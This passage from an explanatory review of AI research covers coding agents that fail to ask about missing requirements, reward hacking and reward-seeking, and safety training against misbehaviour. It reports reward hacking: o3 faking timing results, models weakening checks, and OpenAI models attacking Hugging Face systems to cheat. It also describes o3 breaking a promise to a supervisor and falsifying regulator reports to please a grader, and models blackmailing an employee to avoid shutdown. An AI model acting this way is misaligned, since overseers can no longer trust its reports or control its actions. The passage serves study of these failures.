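The researchers started with 300 tasks that strong models could mostly solve. Half were software problems that require the agent to change a large body of existing code, and half were database questions that the agent answers by writing a query in SQL. Annotators then rewrote each task to have three to five gaps, for a total of 1,131. About 42% of the gaps are missing facts, such as a request to count "quick pit stops" that leaves out how quick they must be. Another 36% are ambiguities, such as "countries in the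 Middle East", and 22% are contradictions, such as a question about northern California that names schools in southern California.

The researchers kept a gap only if it had one definite answer that an agent could neither find in the files nor plausibly guess. They also kept a task only if models that could not ask anyone failed it at least 95% of the time and at least one model did well when given all the answers.

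### How agents ask, and how Ask-F1 scores them

The agent asks by calling a tool named ask_human. A language model behind the tool compares the question with the list of gaps and returns the stored answer if the question targets one of them, or "irrelevant question" if it doesn't. Each question can settle only one gap, and very broad questions get no answer. This makes the test somewhat harsher than real work, where a helpful colleague might well answer a broad question.

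Most gaps become apparent only after the agent has started work. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 found 63% of the gaps when it could explore the database and 11% when it could only read the request.

Ask-F1 balances asking too little against asking too much. Recall is the share of gaps that the agent's questions resolve, and precision is the share of its questions that target a gap:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

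Ask-F1 stays close to the lower of precision and recall. Suppose a task has five gaps. An agent that asks 50 questions and resolves four gaps has a recall of 80% but a precision of 8%, so its Ask-F1 is 2 × 0.08 × 0.8 / 0.88, or 14.5%. An agent that asks only one question and resolves one gap has a precision of 100% and a recall of 20%, so its Ask-F1 is 33%. An agent that asks five questions and resolves four gaps scores 80% on all three measures.

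The table shows the results for four models. A task counts as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded.

| Model and type of task | Solved with full information | Solved when the agent had to ask | Recall | Precision | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex, database | 87% | 5% | 15% | 25% | 1.0 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, database | 86% | 17% | 23% | 38% | 1.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, database | 89% | 34% | 60% | 47% | 6.6 |
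| Claude Opus 4.6, database | 91% | 38% | 62% | 62% | 4.5 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex, software | 72% | 3% | 26% | 69% | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, software | 64% | 2% | 31% | 61% | 1.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, software | 88% | 7% | 38% | 57% | 2.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, software | 69% | 12% | 36% | 28% | 4.7 |

With full information, the models solved 86% to 91% of the database tasks and 64% to 88% of the software tasks. When information was missing and they had to decide whether to ask for it, none solved more than 38% of the database tasks or 12% of the software tasks. The two GPT models asked fewer than two questions per task, so they could rarely have resolved three or more gaps.

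### Why one missed gap is so costly

These drops make the agents' questioning look worse than it was, because missing one gap is usually enough to fail a task. For example, if a task has four gaps and an agent finds each independently with a probability of 0.62 (Claude Opus 4.6's recall on the database tasks), it has a 0.62⁴, or about 15%, chance of finding all four in a single attempt.

With three independent attempts, the chance that at least one finds all four gaps is about 38%, which matches the model's actual score. The same calculation with Gemini 3.1 Pro's recall gives 34%, which also matches its score. These matches are partly luck, because the number of gaps varies and an agent can find them all and still write a bad query. For GPT-5.4 Pro, the calculation gives less than 1%, but the model solved 17% of tasks. Either most of the gaps it found were in a few tasks, or it solved some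 tasks without finding every gap.

Elfeki and colleagues conclude that the agents can code but lack judgement about when to ask, and the results with full information support this. But Claude Opus 4.6's fall from 91% to 38% on the database tasks corresponds to missing about four gaps in ten, so its failing is less dramatic than the drop suggests.

### Missing a gap and ignoring one

A coding agent might fail to ask about missing information because it didn't notice the gap, or it might notice the gap and go ahead anyway. Only the second case can be a concept-selection failure, and only in a limited sense. The files don't specify how short a pit stop must be to count as "quick", so the agent can't know the user's exact meaning without asking. At most, it knows that the user has a particular threshold in mind but acts as if any reasonable threshold would do.

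Elfeki and colleagues had a language model sort more than 3,600 failures by cause. On the database tasks, at least three quarters of the GPT models' reasoning failures came from wrong beliefs. For example, when a request concerned mentorship badges, GPT-5.4 dropped the word "mentorship" and searched for any badge. Such cases show no sign that the model had detected a problem.

Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes behaved differently. The researchers report that it recognised it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway in 45% of its "alignment" failures, a category for agents that pursue the wrong goal or make up information. This figure comes from only 20 failures, in runs where the agent had no one to ask. In runs where it could ask, the share was 40% of another 20 failures.

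Other models also submitted work despite evidence that it was wrong. With the asking tool available, the same label applied to 12 of 34 such failures for GPT-5.3 Codex and 11 of 35 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Only Claude stated that a task was impossible, which is better evidence that it had noticed the gap. HiL-Bench therefore contains a few likely concept-selection failures and many more cases in which the agent worked from a wrong belief.

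### Telling complete tasks from incomplete ones

Every HiL-Bench task has gaps, so an agent that always asks a few specific questions will do well without judging whether it needs to ask. In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used both complete and incomplete tasks. They took 500 reports of software problems from the code-sharing site GitHub and had GPT-4o write a shorter, vaguer version of each.

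Agents received one of the two versions and an instruction about asking questions. The neutral instruction allowed them to ask if anything was unclear, and the strong one described asking as critical to success.

| Model | Neutral: asks when details are missing | Neutral: asks when the report is complete | Strong: asks when details are missing | Strong: asks when the report is complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
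| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56% | 8% | 82% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 19% | 0% | 90% | 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 3% | 0% | 34% | 6% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 69% | 30% | 6% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43% | 46% | 94% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The strong instruction made Claude Sonnet 4 better at deciding when to ask, and it decided correctly 89% of the time. The same instruction made Llama ask about almost everything, even when no details were missing. The vague versions should have been easy to spot, because GPT-4o removed code and error messages that real vague reports often include. The researchers counted only questions in an agent's first three turns, so they may have missed later ones.

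In a separate experiment, the researchers required the agents to ask questions. Every model then solved more of the vague reports, with relative gains of up to 74%. Qwen 3 Coder, which never asked when it had the choice, asked about six questions per report and solved 46% of them. It could evidently ask useful questions, but this does not show that it had detected the missing information when it did not ask.

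In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how much agents gain from each question they ask. They removed one or two pieces of information from tasks in three benchmarks, then ran agents on the altered tasks to see which gaps mattered. The final set of 285 altered tasks includes some with harmless gaps, which agents could reliably fill in themselves. Depending on the benchmark, GPT-5.2 asked questions in 81% to 97% of runs, Gemini 3 Pro in 12% to 63%, and Gemini 3 Flash in 0% to 50%.

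Pu and colleagues conclude that GPT-5.2 asks too much and the Gemini models too little. On 100 tasks that involved calling outside tools, being able to ask raised the success rates of both GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 32 percentage points. But GPT-5.2 gained less than half as much per question as Claude, so it probably asked more than necessary. On 100 software tasks, asking raised GPT-5.2's success rate from 69% to 91%, while Gemini 3 Flash never asked and stayed at about 73%. Whether GPT-5.2 asks too much therefore depends on how much its questions disrupt the user's work.

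Users can influence how often an agent asks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 266 questions in 300 runs when Pu and colleagues told it that the user was ready to answer, but only 124 when they told it that the user was very busy. The average gain in progress through the tasks also fell, from 25.6 to 16.7 points, so the extra questions had been useful.

How often a model asks also varies between studies. In *LHAW*, on simulated office work, GPT-5.2 asked in 87% of runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 79% and Gemini 3 Flash in 32%. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) reports rates of 52%, 23% and 0% for the same models on incomplete tasks from the same office benchmark. When GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked, their first question came on average 43% and 50% of the way through their work, by which time an agent may already have built on a wrong assumption.

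### What reasoning and warnings change

In *ClarifyCodeBench*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) deleted one to three details from each of 419 short programming problems. They told models to ask one question at a time if anything was ambiguous, and otherwise to write the code. They conclude that extended reasoning improves the models' code more than their questions.

The evidence on the effect of extended reasoning is thin, because only one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was tested both with and without it. Reasoning raised the model's success on complete problems from 48.8% to 50.0%, a difference of about five problems. On incomplete problems, its success fell from 38.2% to 34.3%. It asked an average of 0.29 questions without reasoning and 0.24 with it, although the problems had an average of 1.65 gaps. Reasoning clearly did not make this model ask more, and the improvement on complete problems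 is too small to mean much.

Handling several missing details was again much harder than handling one. Gemini 2.5 Flash asked about a single missing detail 27% of the time. When two were missing, it asked about both 8% of the time, close to the 7% we would expect if it had an independent 27% chance of asking about each.

Some of the deletions left no real gap in the instructions. One problem asks for the shortest palindrome (a text that reads the same in both directions) that begins with a given string. Fang and colleagues deleted an example in which ABC becomes ABCBA, and the model wrote a program that outputs ABCCBA. They count this as a failure to clarify, but the remaining text still specified the shortest palindrome, which is ABCBA. In another example, the model started with an empty stack of cards although the text still gave its size as 100. In both cases the model could have avoided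 the error by following the instructions it had, without asking a question.

Warnings improve agents' ability to notice gaps more clearly than they improve final results. Tao, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested this with web-search agents rather than coding agents in *When Search Agents Should Ask*. Their benchmark, DiscoBench, has 211 multi-step questions containing 463 ambiguous or mistaken descriptions. A warning that a question might be ambiguous raised ten models' average detection score, which combines precision and recall as Ask-F1 does, from 45.3% to 64.9%. The share of correct final answers rose only from 28.6% to 33.7%.

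Part of the reason is probably that, as in HiL-Bench, an error at any step can make the final answer wrong. But noticing more ambiguities did not make every model more accurate. With the warning, Claude Opus 4.7's detection score rose by 20 points, but its final accuracy fell from 39.8% to 38.9%.

Tao and colleagues also compared what agents did at the ambiguous steps. Agents that searched and then asked the user got past 93.4% of them, compared with 56.5% for those that guessed quickly and 51.9% for those that searched repeatedly before guessing. The researchers argue that repeated searching often means an agent has already seen several candidates, and so registered the ambiguity but guessed anyway. That would likely be a concept-selection failure. But an agent may also keep searching because the step is hard, so repeated searching alone doesn't show whether it noticed the ambiguity.

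### Training agents to ask

Elfeki and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters, to ask better questions. Ask-F1 is a single score for a whole task, which gives the model little guidance about individual questions, so they replaced it with a two-part reward. The model earned 0.3 points for each question that targeted a gap and lost 0.1 for each that was irrelevant or repeated. At the end of the task, it also received a reward equal to the share of gaps it had found.

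In an invented example with four gaps, a model that asks five questions and finds three gaps scores 3 × 0.3 − 2 × 0.1 + 0.75 = 1.45 points. A model that asks 50 questions and finds all four scores 4 × 0.3 − 46 × 0.1 + 1 = −2.4 points.

The researchers trained one version of the model on 120 database tasks and another on 120 software tasks. Each version asked better questions and solved more tasks when tested on 30 unseen tasks of the kind it had trained on. Each version's Ask-F1 also rose on the other kind of task, but by less. This suggests that the models had learned more than where gaps tend to occur in databases or in code.

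Elfeki and colleagues go further and conclude that the model learned to detect uncertainty it cannot resolve alone. But all the training tasks had gaps, so a general habit of asking a few specific questions could have produced the same improvement. Testing the trained models on tasks without gaps would help distinguish these explanations.

Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) trained a smaller, 8-billion-parameter model only to ask questions before another model wrote the code. They rewarded it for questions that the report had not already answered, were specific to the problem, could be answered by a user, and covered the details most useful for a solution, such as error messages.

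The coding model solved 22.4% of 250 incomplete software reports without any questions, and 41.6% when given the full reports. It solved 35.6% when GPT-5 asked an average of 5.1 questions, and 36.8% when the smaller, trained model asked an average of 3.0. The smaller model matched GPT-5 with 41% fewer questions.

When the researchers left out the reward for answerable questions, success fell to 24.4%, barely better than asking no questions. They attribute the drop to unanswerable questions cluttering the information given to the coding model. But the share of answerable questions fell only from 37% to 34%, so the added clutter can hardly explain the whole drop.

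Better instructions can also make agents ask more. In *HiL-Dynamics*, Trinh, Luu and colleagues (2026) ran HiL-Bench tasks in commercial coding tools. Claude Code, Codex and Antigravity have built-in ways to ask the user a question, but the agents seldom used them, sometimes because the tools discourage or prevent questions once coding has begun. After the researchers added instructions about asking and a separate tool for it, success rose from 7% to 53% for Codex (running GPT-5.5), but only from 3% to 15% for Claude Code (running Claude Opus 4.7).

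Codex and Claude Code responded to different wording. A warning that the agent would fail if it did not ask raised Codex's average number of questions from 0.5 to 4.7, while Claude Code asked only 0.9 more. Claude Code improved more when the instructions forbade it to infer answers from existing code. Much of Codex's failure to ask came from its default setup, since the same model asked far more useful questions when the instructions required them. Such strict instructions might also produce needless questions on tasks that are already fully specified.

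### Newer models and paid work

Newer models do much better on HiL-Bench. In early December 2026, Muse Wonder 1.0 led the leaderboard on Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* page with 79.7, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 77.3 and Grok 4.7 with 76.0. Their margins of error, each more than four points, overlap. GPT-6 Astra scored 65.3, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 38.3 and GPT-5.4 scored 9.7. The scores appear to be percentages of tasks solved, because nearly all correspond to a whole number of tasks out of 300.

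These figures can be compared with each other but not with the original results, since Scale Labs initially reported 24% for Claude Opus 4.6 over both kinds of task. Progress has been uneven, with GPT-5.6 Sol scoring 32.3, below GPT-5.5's 39.7, and Claude Opus 4.8 scoring below Claude Opus 4.7. Older models could already solve most of the tasks when given full information, so better coding alone is unlikely to explain the rise in scores. The newest models are probably much better at getting the missing information, although 200 of the 300 tasks are public and could have influenced their training.

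*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the test closest to paid work. Its 100 tasks come from jobs on the freelance marketplace Upwork that each paid at least $4,000. The agent first questions a simulated client, then builds the software without further help. Because the agent is instructed to clarify important details, the test measures how well it asks questions and uses the answers, not whether it decides to ask.

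GPT-6 Astra did best of nine models, passing every test on 67% of the projects. GPT-5.6 Luna completed 6% of the projects with no contact with the client, 49% after asking questions, and 75% when it had the complete requirements from the start.

Li and colleagues also checked whether the agents had understood the client's answers. After the conversation with the client, one copy of the agent wrote the software while another answered questions about 512 requirements. Depending on the model, the second copy explained 6.1% to 7.8% of the requirements correctly, but the software did not meet them. A correct explanation is better evidence that the agent held the intended concept than its not asking about a gap. But the failures may be ordinary programming mistakes, and the researchers do not report whether the software followed a different reading of the requirement.

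All of these tests replace the real user, who might reply late, vaguely or not at all, with a language model or a stored set of answers, so they cannot measure how often agents guess wrongly in everyday use. When real clients in the Upwork conversations added requirements after their initial request, an average of 69% of these came in the first quarter of the conversation. An agent that asked questions only at the start could learn much of what it needed, but some requirements would probably emerge only later.

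## Models that take a shortcut they know the user did not want

A model can sometimes describe what the user wanted and still do something else, unlike a coding agent that guesses at a missing requirement, which usually doesn't know what the user wanted. In reward hacking, a model earns a high score by exploiting the way its work is scored instead of doing the task. The intended concept is "solve the problem", and the competing one is "pass the check". Both lead to the same behaviour unless a flaw in the check lets something other than a real solution pass.

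In a well-known early case, a game-playing agent steered a boat in circles to collect bonuses and never finished the race. It had no general knowledge of what the objects in the game stood for, so it could not have known that its designers wanted something else. Language models usually have that general knowledge.

### What o3 did when it could see the scoring

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (June 2025) describes tests in which models worked alone on software and AI research tasks. METR, which evaluates AI models, had first tried the tasks on people to make sure the instructions were clear. In one task, OpenAI's o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics processor. Instead, it returned the answer the scoring system had already calculated and interfered with the timing so that the program seemed to take almost no time.

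An early version of o3 took this kind of shortcut in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a large set of software tasks. On RE-Bench, a smaller set of research tasks, the rate was about 30%, and on one task o3 cheated in every run. METR suggests that the difference arose because o3 could read the whole scoring program in RE-Bench, although those tasks may also have been harder.

These rates may be too low, because METR used two methods to find suspicious runs and each missed cases that the other found. One method looked for unusually high scores, and the other had Claude 3.7 Sonnet read the transcripts. On runs by an older model, both methods found the same two cases, the transcript reading found two more, and the score check found one more. Some cases were also hard to classify. On one task, o3 often tried to read an answer file that did not exist, and METR counted this as reward hacking.

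To test whether o3 understood what it was doing, METR asked it ten times whether its plan for the graphics task fitted the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. But on some other tasks it reliably answered that its shortcut was what the user wanted, so those cases are not evidence that it held the intended concept.

METR also added instructions to a task in which o3 had to make a training program run faster, and counted how often its first response contained a plan to cheat. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reprints the results:

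| Added instruction | Runs with a plan to cheat |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods the designer likely intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| Take no shortcuts, because the work will help Alzheimer's research | 70% |

The figures show that telling o3 not to cheat had little effect on this task, even with a stated medical purpose, though METR thinks o3 may have recognised that purpose as invented. Each figure comes from 20 runs, so the differences from the original 80% could easily be chance. METR chose a task on which o3 often cheated, so the results don't show how common cheating is in general.

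People who did the same tasks could earn more money with a higher score. METR knows of only one who cheated the way the models did. But people had easier ways to cheat, such as starting their clock late, and a few did that.

### More elaborate cases in 2026

Newer models still cheat. According to Rogero, METR found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of its attempts at an early version of a programming test called MirrorCode. In June 2026, METR reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with the same setup. METR did not consider the resulting scores a robust measure of what Sol could do.

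The methods have also become more elaborate. In July 2026, OpenAI models attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on tests they had been assigned. Rogero describes a pattern of escalation in which agents look for another route to the answers when they find one closed.

Other 2026 figures are harder to interpret. The coding company Cursor had a model review 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 on a set of software problems, and judged that 63% of Opus's successful solutions came from finding a known fix. Whether that is cheating depends on the instructions, since a programmer at work would be right to look for an existing fix. On Thaman's reward hacking benchmark, 72% of episodes included an explicit justification, and Thaman suggests that models often present exploits as legitimate problem-solving.

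Rogero found no agreement on whether more capable models cheat more. Cursor's data suggest that they do, except among GPT models. Results from another benchmark, ImpossibleBench, also suggest this, except among Claude models. On SpecBench, however, more capable models cheated less. Thaman found that models that behave well on standard tasks may cheat on harder versions. A low cheating rate on easy tasks is therefore weak evidence that a model has stopped preferring to pass the check.

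Some evidence also comes from ordinary use. The research organisation Transluce searched transcripts of people working with coding agents for cases where the agent overstated its success or weakened the checks on its work. It rated nearly 2% of the transcripts as severe cases.

### Setting the grader against the developer

A model asked about its intentions may answer wrongly, or say what it expects the questioner wants to hear. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues from Apollo Research and OpenAI (2026) therefore changed what models believed about their grader, the automated process that scores their work, and measured whether the models' behaviour changed too. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its actions depend on its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

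The researchers trained models on invented memos, news articles and style guides, about 4,600 for each set of beliefs. The documents described what each party preferred but not how AI models behaved, so the models had no behaviour to imitate. The researchers used documents rather than stating the grader's preferences in a prompt because a model may suspect a test. In one such case, a model chose what users wanted on the grounds that graders would reward that choice.

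At first, the documents covered one party at a time, which made the results ambiguous. Suppose a model learns that graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way of building lists in the programming language Python, and begins to write more of them. It may be doing so to please the grader, or because it has concluded that users like them too. The researchers saw this kind of inference in a model they had trained to please OpenAI's leadership. When it learned that EU law favoured comprehensions, it reasoned that the leadership must endorse the law.

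So they put the parties in conflict. They trained one copy of a model to believe that the grader G wants a feature *f* while the developer D wants the opposite, and a second copy to believe the reverse. The measure is the difference in how often the two copies produce *f*:

gap = rate(G wants f, D wants not-f) − rate(G wants not-f, D wants f)

A model that follows the grader has a positive gap, one that follows the developer has a negative gap, and one that ignores both has a gap of zero. This separates what a model knows from what it chooses, because each copy is trained on documents that describe what both parties want. If a copy acts against the developer's wishes, the reason is probably not that its training left them out.

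The researchers applied this to versions of o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run that aimed only at capabilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needs to complete the task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards completion, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants completion | Gap |
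|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In both cases, the late version mostly did what it believed the grader rewarded, and so went against the leadership. Neither a fixed preference for finishing tasks nor one for honesty would produce this result. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account by the same researchers, describes a similar change in a test where the model suffers consequences unless it falsifies reports to a regulator.

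The 87% is close to the late version's rate before it read any of the documents, so learning that the grader rewards completion changed little. Learning that the grader rewards honesty nearly eliminated the broken promises. In the early version, both sets of documents lowered the rate well below its starting point, probably because they all drew attention to honesty.

The trend also appeared in matters with no right answer, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code. Across 14 coding tests and three such choices, later versions sided more with the grader over users, leadership and an invented EU law. The gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little, so the models had not simply become more obedient to everyone. For these choices, the researchers compared odds instead of percentages, because a rate already near 100% can hardly rise. A rise from 98% to 99%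 then counts about as much as one from 50% to 67%, since both roughly double the odds.

To check the method, they trained three copies of gpt-oss-120b, one to please users, one to please the grader and one to please the leadership. On short Python tasks, each copy showed a gap in favour of the party it was trained to please. They also tested a version of gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research, a safety organisation, had trained to reward hack. Its gap in favour of the grader was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model. The gap changed far less in a second hacking model, based on Kimi K2.5. This matched Redwood's view that the second model had learned to hack less thoroughly.

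The method depends on models recalling the documents, which is a weakness because Højmark and colleagues report that recall was low in some tests. If a late version of o3 recalls facts about graders more readily during coding than an early version does, the gap could grow without any change in whose wishes the model would follow if it recalled both. Using equal numbers of documents about each party doesn't rule this out.

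In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of reinforcement learning, and did not find the same trend. The results for o3 come from a single training run, and the released model also had safety training.

### Why varied training may favour the grader

Training can make a trait more common even if nobody rewards it directly. In an invented example, a model makes 100 attempts at a task, and 50 of them mention the grader. Of those 50, 30 succeed, compared with 20 of the other 50. If training copied only the successful attempts, the share mentioning the grader would rise from 50% to 60%.

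*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested this idea on features inside a model as it learned school mathematics, with rewards based only on correct answers. Over 20 rounds of training, features generally became more active if they had initially correlated with high reward and less active if they had correlated with low reward. These changes levelled off after three to five rounds, while accuracy continued to improve.

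*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, Apollo Research, 2026) presents a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that more varied training, with the same total computation, favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward. For example, if a model's 1,000 training attempts are split evenly between two environments, a trick that works in only one of them can earn reward in at most 500 attempts. With 100 environments, the maximum falls to 10. Working out what the grader checks can help in all 1,000 attempts in both cases.

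An earlier toy model in *Physics of RL* led to the same hypothesis. In that model, reward-seeking reasoning can start out very unlikely and still dominate after training if the training is varied enough.

But doing what the user asked also works in many environments, so variety alone explains why a general strategy would replace narrow tricks, but not why that strategy would be reward-seeking. Flawed graders could explain that, because when a shortcut scores higher than honest work, training favours the model that pursues the grader's verdict. Researchers could test this by varying the number of environments and the share of flawed graders separately, and measuring the gap between grader and developer each time.

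Varied examples may also be a poor remedy. They helped the agent that ran past the coin, but Højmark and colleagues point out that a model will earn the reward in any new environment if it correctly predicts what its grader rewards. In Bayesian terms, varied examples cannot lower the probability of "do what the grader rewards", because the grader decides which behaviour counts as right.

### When the right answer was always A

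A model can also learn to exploit a reward without any concept of a grader. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes reward hacking from reward-seeking. The boat agent was reward hacking but not reward-seeking, because it had no concept of reward. A model that leaves a test alone only because it expects a grader to notice tampering is reward-seeking, although it behaves well.

In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) turned 1,266 school mathematics problems into questions with four options and trained ten small open models on them with reinforcement learning. In one version, the right answer was always option A, while in the other its position varied. The training rewarded only correct answers, so in the first version always choosing A earned the same score as solving the problems.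 The researchers then tested the models on 135 new questions with the right answer in random positions.

Many of the models had learned to choose A. Llama-3.1-8B chose it 94% of the time, compared with 26% after training with varied positions, and its accuracy fell from 82% to 31%. Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A 99% of the time. The larger Qwen models mostly did not learn this habit and kept high accuracy under the same training.

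The models also wrote out their reasoning before they answered. In one case, Qwen2.5-3B correctly worked out that one juice costs $2 more than another, which was option D, but it chose option A, $3. The table shows how often the reasoning supported the right answer while the model chose a wrong one, as a share of all test questions. A language model judged which answer the reasoning supported, except in the last column, which counts only cases where a program found the right number at the end of the reasoning.

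| Model | Positions varied | Always A | Always A, then varied | Always A, by final number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 11% | 43% | 25% | 29% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 6% | 66% | 1% | 19% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 3% | 5% | 1% | 2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 9% | 22% | 14% | 6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2% | 29% | 11% | 16% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 4% | 9% | 8% | 1% |

A model that always chose A would be wrong on about three quarters of the questions. The 66% for Qwen2.5-3B would therefore mean that its reasoning was right on nearly every question it got wrong. The stricter check supports only 19%. The judge also found such mismatches in 22% of answers from the smallest Qwen model after training with varied positions, so it may overcount them. Still, the share rose sharply in several models by either measure.

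These are clear concept-selection failures, because the written reasoning shows that the model could solve the problem and its preference for A shows which other rule it followed. The training may have made these failures more likely. In its first two stages, the models gave only a letter or gave their answer before their reasoning, so they practised choosing A before working through the problem.

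The habit spread to other subjects. On 50 questions about topics such as biology and logic, Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A in 72% to 80% of cases, compared with 24% to 32% after training with varied positions. When asked to choose between earning money by killing people and earning it through honest work, it chose killing 84% of the time if that was option A, and never if it was option B. This difference shows that the model had not come to prefer the harmful option, although a test that always listed that option first could easily have suggested that it had.

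Mishra and colleagues then trained the models for 200 more steps with varied positions. This almost eliminated the mismatches in Qwen2.5-3B, but not in Qwen2.5-1.5B or Llama-3.1-8B. On the 50 questions from other subjects, two of the three training runs of Qwen2.5-1.5B still chose A about 84% of the time. Qwen2.5-1.5B also still chose killing in 70% of cases when that was option A. So a model can improve on the kind of question used to correct it but still favor A on other kinds.

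### A wrong idea of the task, or a different aim

A model that cheats on a test may have misunderstood its task, treating the test as a game in which any route to a high score is allowed. Or it may understand what the user wants and pursue something else. Both cases fit the definition of a concept-selection failure if the model holds the intended concept. Clearer instructions should correct a misunderstanding of the task, but would do little if the model has a different aim.

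METR's results support the second reading for at least some of o3's behaviour. o3 wrote that its plan went against the user's intention, and instructions not to cheat made little difference. In AmbiBench, by contrast, capable models that were unsure which rule was intended mostly followed the right one once the instruction named it. But "do not cheat" leaves a model to decide what counts as cheating. A better test would be to forbid the particular shortcut by name and see whether the model still used it.

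METR asked o3 to judge its plan after o3 had written it, and when asked, a model may recognise a problem that played no part in its earlier choice. Some evidence about the choice itself comes from OpenAI, which ran METR's detector over 2,752 earlier queries to o3 and shared a small sample of the model's private reasoning. In the flagged cases, o3 had reasoned about exploiting the scoring in much the same way as in its visible output. The shortcuts were therefore deliberate, but a model that takes the task for a game may still consider a deliberate shortcut legitimate. The justifications that Thaman counted fit that explanation, though a model could also produce them to excuse a choice it had already made.

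The experiment with opposed beliefs is stronger evidence that the models had a different aim. The behaviour of late versions of o3 depended on what they believed the grader wanted. If they had simply misunderstood the promise test as a demand to finish at any cost, both copies should have broken the promise about equally often. In some cases, their written reasoning also acknowledged the conflict with the developers. One could still say that these models misconceived their task as "do whatever the grader rewards". To find out, one could tell the model plainly that the developer's wishes define the task and see whether it behaves differently.

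The habit of choosing A fits neither reading well, because Qwen2.5-3B gave no sign of thinking that the user wanted A or of wanting a reward. To separate such a habit from reward-seeking, researchers could try to convince a model that nothing will score its work. A habit should persist, while a reward-seeking model should lose its reason for taking the shortcut. The result would be clear only if the model believed them, and Højmark and colleagues note that models are sometimes wrong about whether a grader is present.

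Changing a model's activations could help show whether it failed to apply a concept it held or had a different aim. Højmark and colleagues cite tests by Anthropic in which changing Claude Fable 5's internal representation of the grader altered its behaviour and lowered its reward in training, which suggests that the representation affects what the model does. A similar test would strengthen the model's representation of what the user wants when it chooses a shortcut. If the model then did the task properly, it had probably failed to apply a concept it held. If it still cheated, a different aim would be more likely, provided that the same change made it follow the user's wishes in tasks where no shortcut was available.

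## Safety training that teaches a narrower rule than intended

Developers train models to avoid blackmail, deception and sabotage, mostly with examples of good conduct. Those examples can fit several rules, just as pictures of birds on matching backgrounds can be sorted by the bird or by the background. A model that behaves well in every training conversation may have learned to behave well in general, or only in conversations like those.

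Anthropic ran into this problem with its Claude 4 models. In one fictional test, a model working alone reads a company's email and learns that an employee is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Some models blackmailed him. Nearly all of Claude 4's training against harmful behaviour had consisted of chats in which the model had no tools. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) concluded that this training did not cover situations where a model acts alone, so the model fell back on what it had learned earlier from ordinary text, including science fiction about dangerous AI.

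Two of their results support this explanation. On a test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, so some of its good conduct depended on the name. Training also reduced misbehaviour on the tests somewhat faster when the researchers added descriptions of tools to the training chats, even though the tools were useless for the requests.

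### Scenes like the test and advice unlike it

Kutasov and colleagues first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on responses to scenes like those in the tests. They had Claude generate thousands of these scenes, each with an unethical way to reach a goal, and kept only the responses in which the model did not use it.

For another dataset, they told the model that wrote the responses to think carefully about its role and to oppose deception, then deleted these instructions before training. The resulting responses discussed ethics more.

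In a third dataset, the user faced the dilemma. In one example, a security engineer for a power grid asks how much of the network the automatic defences should be able to affect without human approval. Claude explains the risks on both sides and leaves the decision to the people responsible for the grid. Claude drafted each response in the dataset, then rewrote it to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should think and act.

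The table shows how often the trained models misbehaved, averaged over tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

| Training data added to Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Scenes like the tests, good conduct only | 30 million | 15% |
| Scenes like the tests, with more ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More scenes of the same kind | about 85 million | about 1% |
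| Advice to users | 3 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users, without the final rewriting | – | 19% |

Training on the advice matched the best result from training on test-like scenes, with about 1/28 as much data. It also did better on a separate automated audit for many other kinds of misbehaviour. Training on test-like scenes did not reduce misbehaviour there.

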